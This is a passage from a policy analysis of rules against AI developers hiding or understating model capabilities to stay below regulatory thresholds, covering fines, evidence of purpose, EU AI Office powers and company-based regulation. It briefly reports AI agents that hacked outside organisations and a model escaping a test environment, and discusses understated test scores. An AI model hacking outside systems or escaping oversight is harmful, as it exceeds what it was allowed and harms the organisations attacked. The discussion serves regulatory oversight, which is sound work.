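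**Permitted grounds.** The words "at the same level" stop a company from justifying a particular number by a general wish to save money. A tighter version would allow only strictly necessary limits, as the EU's Court of Justice requires for devices that protect an engine. Operators could no longer cite convenience, but judges would have to decide how much computing a company should buy. An exception for any legitimate reason would be more flexible, but a company with a good lawyer could satisfy it much more easily.

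From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act bans systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's list of possible measures includes data cleaning, refusal training, filters and usage restrictions. A provider could break the law by omitting such limits, so a separate rule against suppressing capability should not penalise their use.

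**Disclosure.** If a regulator instead asked for information only when it suspected something, most operators would be spared the paperwork, but the regulator would often have no reason to suspect a limit it had never heard of. Under a duty to report results, a company could avoid having anything to report by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would encourage developers not to investigate them. Part 5 therefore requires at least one test without the limits, which would have to meet a standard of effort like the one in the EU's Code of Practice.

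**Burden of proof.** If the regulator had to prove purpose throughout, fewer innocent companies would pay the larger fine, but the company holds nearly all the evidence. Alternatively, the regulator could withhold approval until the operator has explained every limit, as American regulators can with vehicles. That works for products that need approval before sale, but most AI systems don't need it. Part 6 would also be unsuitable for criminal charges against individual employees, because they are presumed innocent.

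**Sanction.** The mildest option is only to reclassify the system. This avoids any argument about motive, but gives the company little reason not to hide a limit. Suppose the duties would cost it €1 million, and it expects the regulator to discover one hidden limit in five. If discovery only brings the duties back, hiding the limit costs €200,000 on average. A fine would have to exceed €4 million to make disclosure cheaper, because 0.2 × (€1 million + €4 million) = €1 million. The fine would have to be larger if hiding the limit also let the company release the system earlier.

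### The clause applied to the earlier cases

For the cases outside AI, the table shows how the clause would apply by analogy, with the export limit, the emission limit or the $10,000 cash-reporting limit as the threshold.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute cap, scores with and without it disclosed | No breach | The regulator decides which score counts |
| 30-minute cap, hidden | Breach of part 5, perhaps of part 3(a) | The company must prove it would have chosen 30 minutes anyway |
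| Claude Code, lower default effort | Outside the clause | No threshold at stake |
| Claude Code, repeated deletion of reasoning | Outside the clause | No threshold, and an accident |
| Fable 5, hidden limit on AI development work | Outside the clause | No threshold; deception law fits better |
| Fable 5, classifier added in June | No breach | The government knew of it and tested it |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals in the public version | No breach if disclosed | Refusals may count for public use, but not for theft |
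| Model planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Outside the clause | Its small size is not a covered limit |
| Training run stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Outside the clause | Finishing it would take about 9% more compute |
| Score of 35% submitted, 60% withheld | Breach of part 5, probably of part 3(a) | The developer hid the better result |
| Nvidia's A800 | No breach | The data sheet showed the slower link |
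| Volkswagen's test software | Breach | It hid how the cars behaved on the road |
| Slowed iPhones | Outside the clause | No threshold; consumer law applies |
| MacPherson's 32 deposits | Breach | He split the cash to prevent a report |
| Taylor's paired deposits | No breach | The same teller usually saw both |

The hidden 30-minute cap is a hard case because both of the company's reasons for it were real. Under part 4, it does not matter that the general counsel signed the memo. The company has to show what the finance director would have chosen alone. If a budget written before the threshold existed already proposed a 30-minute cap, the company has a good defence to the larger fine. If that budget proposed 45 minutes, the company has no such defence, but a regulator could take into account that a 45-minute cap would have achieved two-thirds of the saving when setting the fine. In either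 case, the company pays something for hiding the cap.

Part 3(b) raises a separate question about the company's duties. If customers cannot remove the cap, the company might have to have its security audited but not its public product, because the cap reduces the risk of public misuse but not the risk of theft.

The stopped training run is hard for the opposite reason. The clause doesn't cover the developer, even though almost none of the other cases offers better evidence of purpose. Raising the limit in part 1 from 1% to 10% of the original compute would bring this developer under the clause, but also one that stopped because its budget had run out or because the last tenth of the run didn't seem worth the cost.

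It is better for the rule not to cover a training run stopped just short of the threshold. By Pistillo and Villalobos' figures, finishing the run would have lowered the model's error by only about 1.2%. The compute figure is true, and the regulator can ask for it. If the developer later resumes training, it will cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission. Some people may still think that deliberately stopping just short of a legal line deserves a penalty in itself.

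### What can show purpose

Messages between staff are the most direct evidence, especially those that compare options the company rejected. They are also the easiest evidence for a company to control, because communications with outside lawyers are usually privileged and a company that expects an investigation can move the discussion out of writing. Messages that engineers wrote while working on the limit, before lawyers became involved, are likely to be more candid.

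Timing is harder to disguise. An operator that imposes a cap a week after a regulator publishes its test, and lifts it a week after the system is classified, needs to explain why. But operators change their products constantly, so some changes will fall close to a regulatory date by chance. In about six weeks, for example, Anthropic made three changes that affected the quality of Claude Code.

A regulator can easily check whether the released version differs from the tested one if the tester records a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights and settings that changes if anyone alters them. The regulator computes the code again from the product on sale and compares the two. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which may have been a bug fix. The operator should be able to say what it altered and whether it repeated the test.

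Costs that do not match the stated reason can be the most persuasive evidence, because a regulator can check them against records made for other purposes. The company with the 30-minute cap says the cap halved its computing bill. Suppose its logs from before the cap show that, of every 100 tasks, 98 took five minutes and two took 90 minutes, for a total of 670 minutes. The cap would reduce that to 550 minutes, a saving of 18%. The finance director may have made an honest mistake, but the saving would be far less than the company claimed, and the regulator could ask what other reasons it had for the cap.

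### Records, auditors and employees

An operator should keep this evidence, including its settings, test results and reasons, for as long as it relies on being below the threshold, so that the evidence is available when somebody asks for it. Disclosure under part 5 would help because it commits the operator to a reason early, as a vehicle maker's declaration does.

Independent testers can supply evidence only of a limit's effect. Auditors with access to budgets, logs and staff can also supply evidence of its purpose. Yew and colleagues recommend that independent third parties carry out risk assessments under the AI Act, because companies otherwise use technical protections, and their own descriptions of those protections, to reduce their duties. They note that the Act provides for only a limited role for outside assessors at first, because certifiers have little experience.

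California has moved away from compulsory audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require an audit. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A developer that published a score it knew to be much too low could breach that ban, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

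An employee may be the only person who can explain why a setting was chosen. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which covers reports under the AI Act, defines breaches to include lawful conduct that defeats the object or purpose of EU rules. An engineer who reported a plan to stay technically below a threshold could be protected without proving that the plan was illegal. If the employer then dismissed the engineer, it would have to prove that the report was not the reason.

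SB 53 is narrower. It protects certain employees who work on critical safety risks, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An accountant who noticed that a cap saved no money would probably not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. That may resolve some problems early, but it is less useful when senior managers chose the limit.

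### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand their documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. A provider that gives an incomplete or misleading answer can face the Act's maximum fine for general-purpose model providers, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

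The AI Office issued its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began. One set covered safety and security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. None of the requests is known to concern a model held below a threshold, though the questions about outside evaluations come closest to that issue.

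Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If it does not, the Commission might find it harder to demand records of how developers test models before release, which would matter for any rule about understated test results.

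Articles 91 and 92 are better suited to finding out what a model can do than why its developer limited it. They do not let officials enter offices or question staff. The July omnibus gave the AI Office those powers over a different group of products, including most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those products, officials may inspect premises in the EU, copy records, ask employees for explanations and order a company to preserve documents. They can also appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

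An investigator could therefore look into the reason for a time cap on a finished product more easily than the reason for a model's size. The company could also end such a case by offering binding commitments, for example to report its scores with and without the cap. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks a commitment or supplied misleading information.

Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model are another source of information. They use the model every day and may notice that it performs better than its published test results suggest, and they have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. Those that benefit from light regulation may keep quiet, however.

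### Chilled safety work, trade secrets and uncertainty

A rule against suppression could discourage developers from adding limits that protect the public. Suppose a developer is considering a biology filter that would also move its product below a threshold. If its lawyers fear an investigation, it might release the product without the filter, or delay both. The model clause reduces this risk, because a developer that discloses the filter cannot breach part 3(a), whatever its motives. But disclosure takes time, and operators sometimes need to add a safeguard within hours. They should be able to install it first and report it within a couple of weeks.

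The paperwork would still be a burden. A large operator may have hundreds of filters, instructions and account settings, many of them interacting, and might not know which ones affect a result. Part 5 could produce long lists that obscure the one important limit, as vehicle declarations can. Requiring operators to rank limits by how much they change the score would help, but they would need to run more tests.

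Trade secrets are a harder problem. A list of safeguards, with how much each one lowers the system's score, would help attackers and show competitors how the product works. Anthropic hid its limit on Fable 5 partly because of the risk from attackers. The European Union protects business secrets in the AI Office's file when the company under investigation or someone else has an interest in keeping them confidential, but the Office may disclose what it needs to prove a breach. A regulator could go further and read the most sensitive lists on the company's premises, but outsiders would then have to trust its judgement without being able to check it.

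Companies could also fairly complain that they would not know whether they were complying, because lawyers could argue for years about "main purposes" and "durably". Questions about how to apply a law can stay open long after it passes. The AI Act's high-risk categories became law in August 2024, but the Commission's guidelines on how to apply them were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

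British tax law deals with some of this uncertainty through published guidance and its independent panel. An AI regulator could also give advance rulings, with a deadline like the 25 days that American officials have to object to sales of certain chips. Companies might submit one design after another until they found the weakest acceptable limit. This risk is tolerable because the regulator would see each attempt and could change the threshold if too many dangerous products passed.

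### Regulating companies instead of models

Another response, which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, is to base the most important duties on the company, which removes the reason for keeping any one model small. Their sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties then apply to the developer's activities as a whole, including security, internal use of models and protection against sabotage by staff.

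Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute is becoming hard to measure, for example because a regulator has to decide whether to count failed runs. If developers choose whichever method keeps a model just below the threshold, regulators may have to audit training practices, which costs regulators and developers money without making anything safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, even though it could outperform many of the most advanced models in coding and mathematics.

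Under their rule, the company with the 30-minute cap would gain nothing by lowering its score if it spent more than $1 billion a year. A large developer would also gain nothing by stopping a training run early. The rule would also cover dangers from combining models. For example, a company might have one highly capable model without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could cause serious harm.

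A company could still try to stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to divide their research budget among several legal entities, but answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat such entities as one company. Banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control, and labour law has a test for whether separate firms really operate as one. Few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier of AI, so an artificial division would be easy to notice.

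Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would miss some capable developers. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, a company with low other research costs could pay for nine such runs in a year and still spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

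Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a mixed rule, which would cover any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. A developer would have a reason to keep its models below that threshold only until one crossed it. Regulators would still need to know about hidden limits at companies that remain below both thresholds. Large companies would have to be honest about test results too, because the duties they consider include regular reports on newly discovered capabilities. A covered company could not escape regulation by understating what its models can do, but it might still want to avoid the attention an alarming result would bring.
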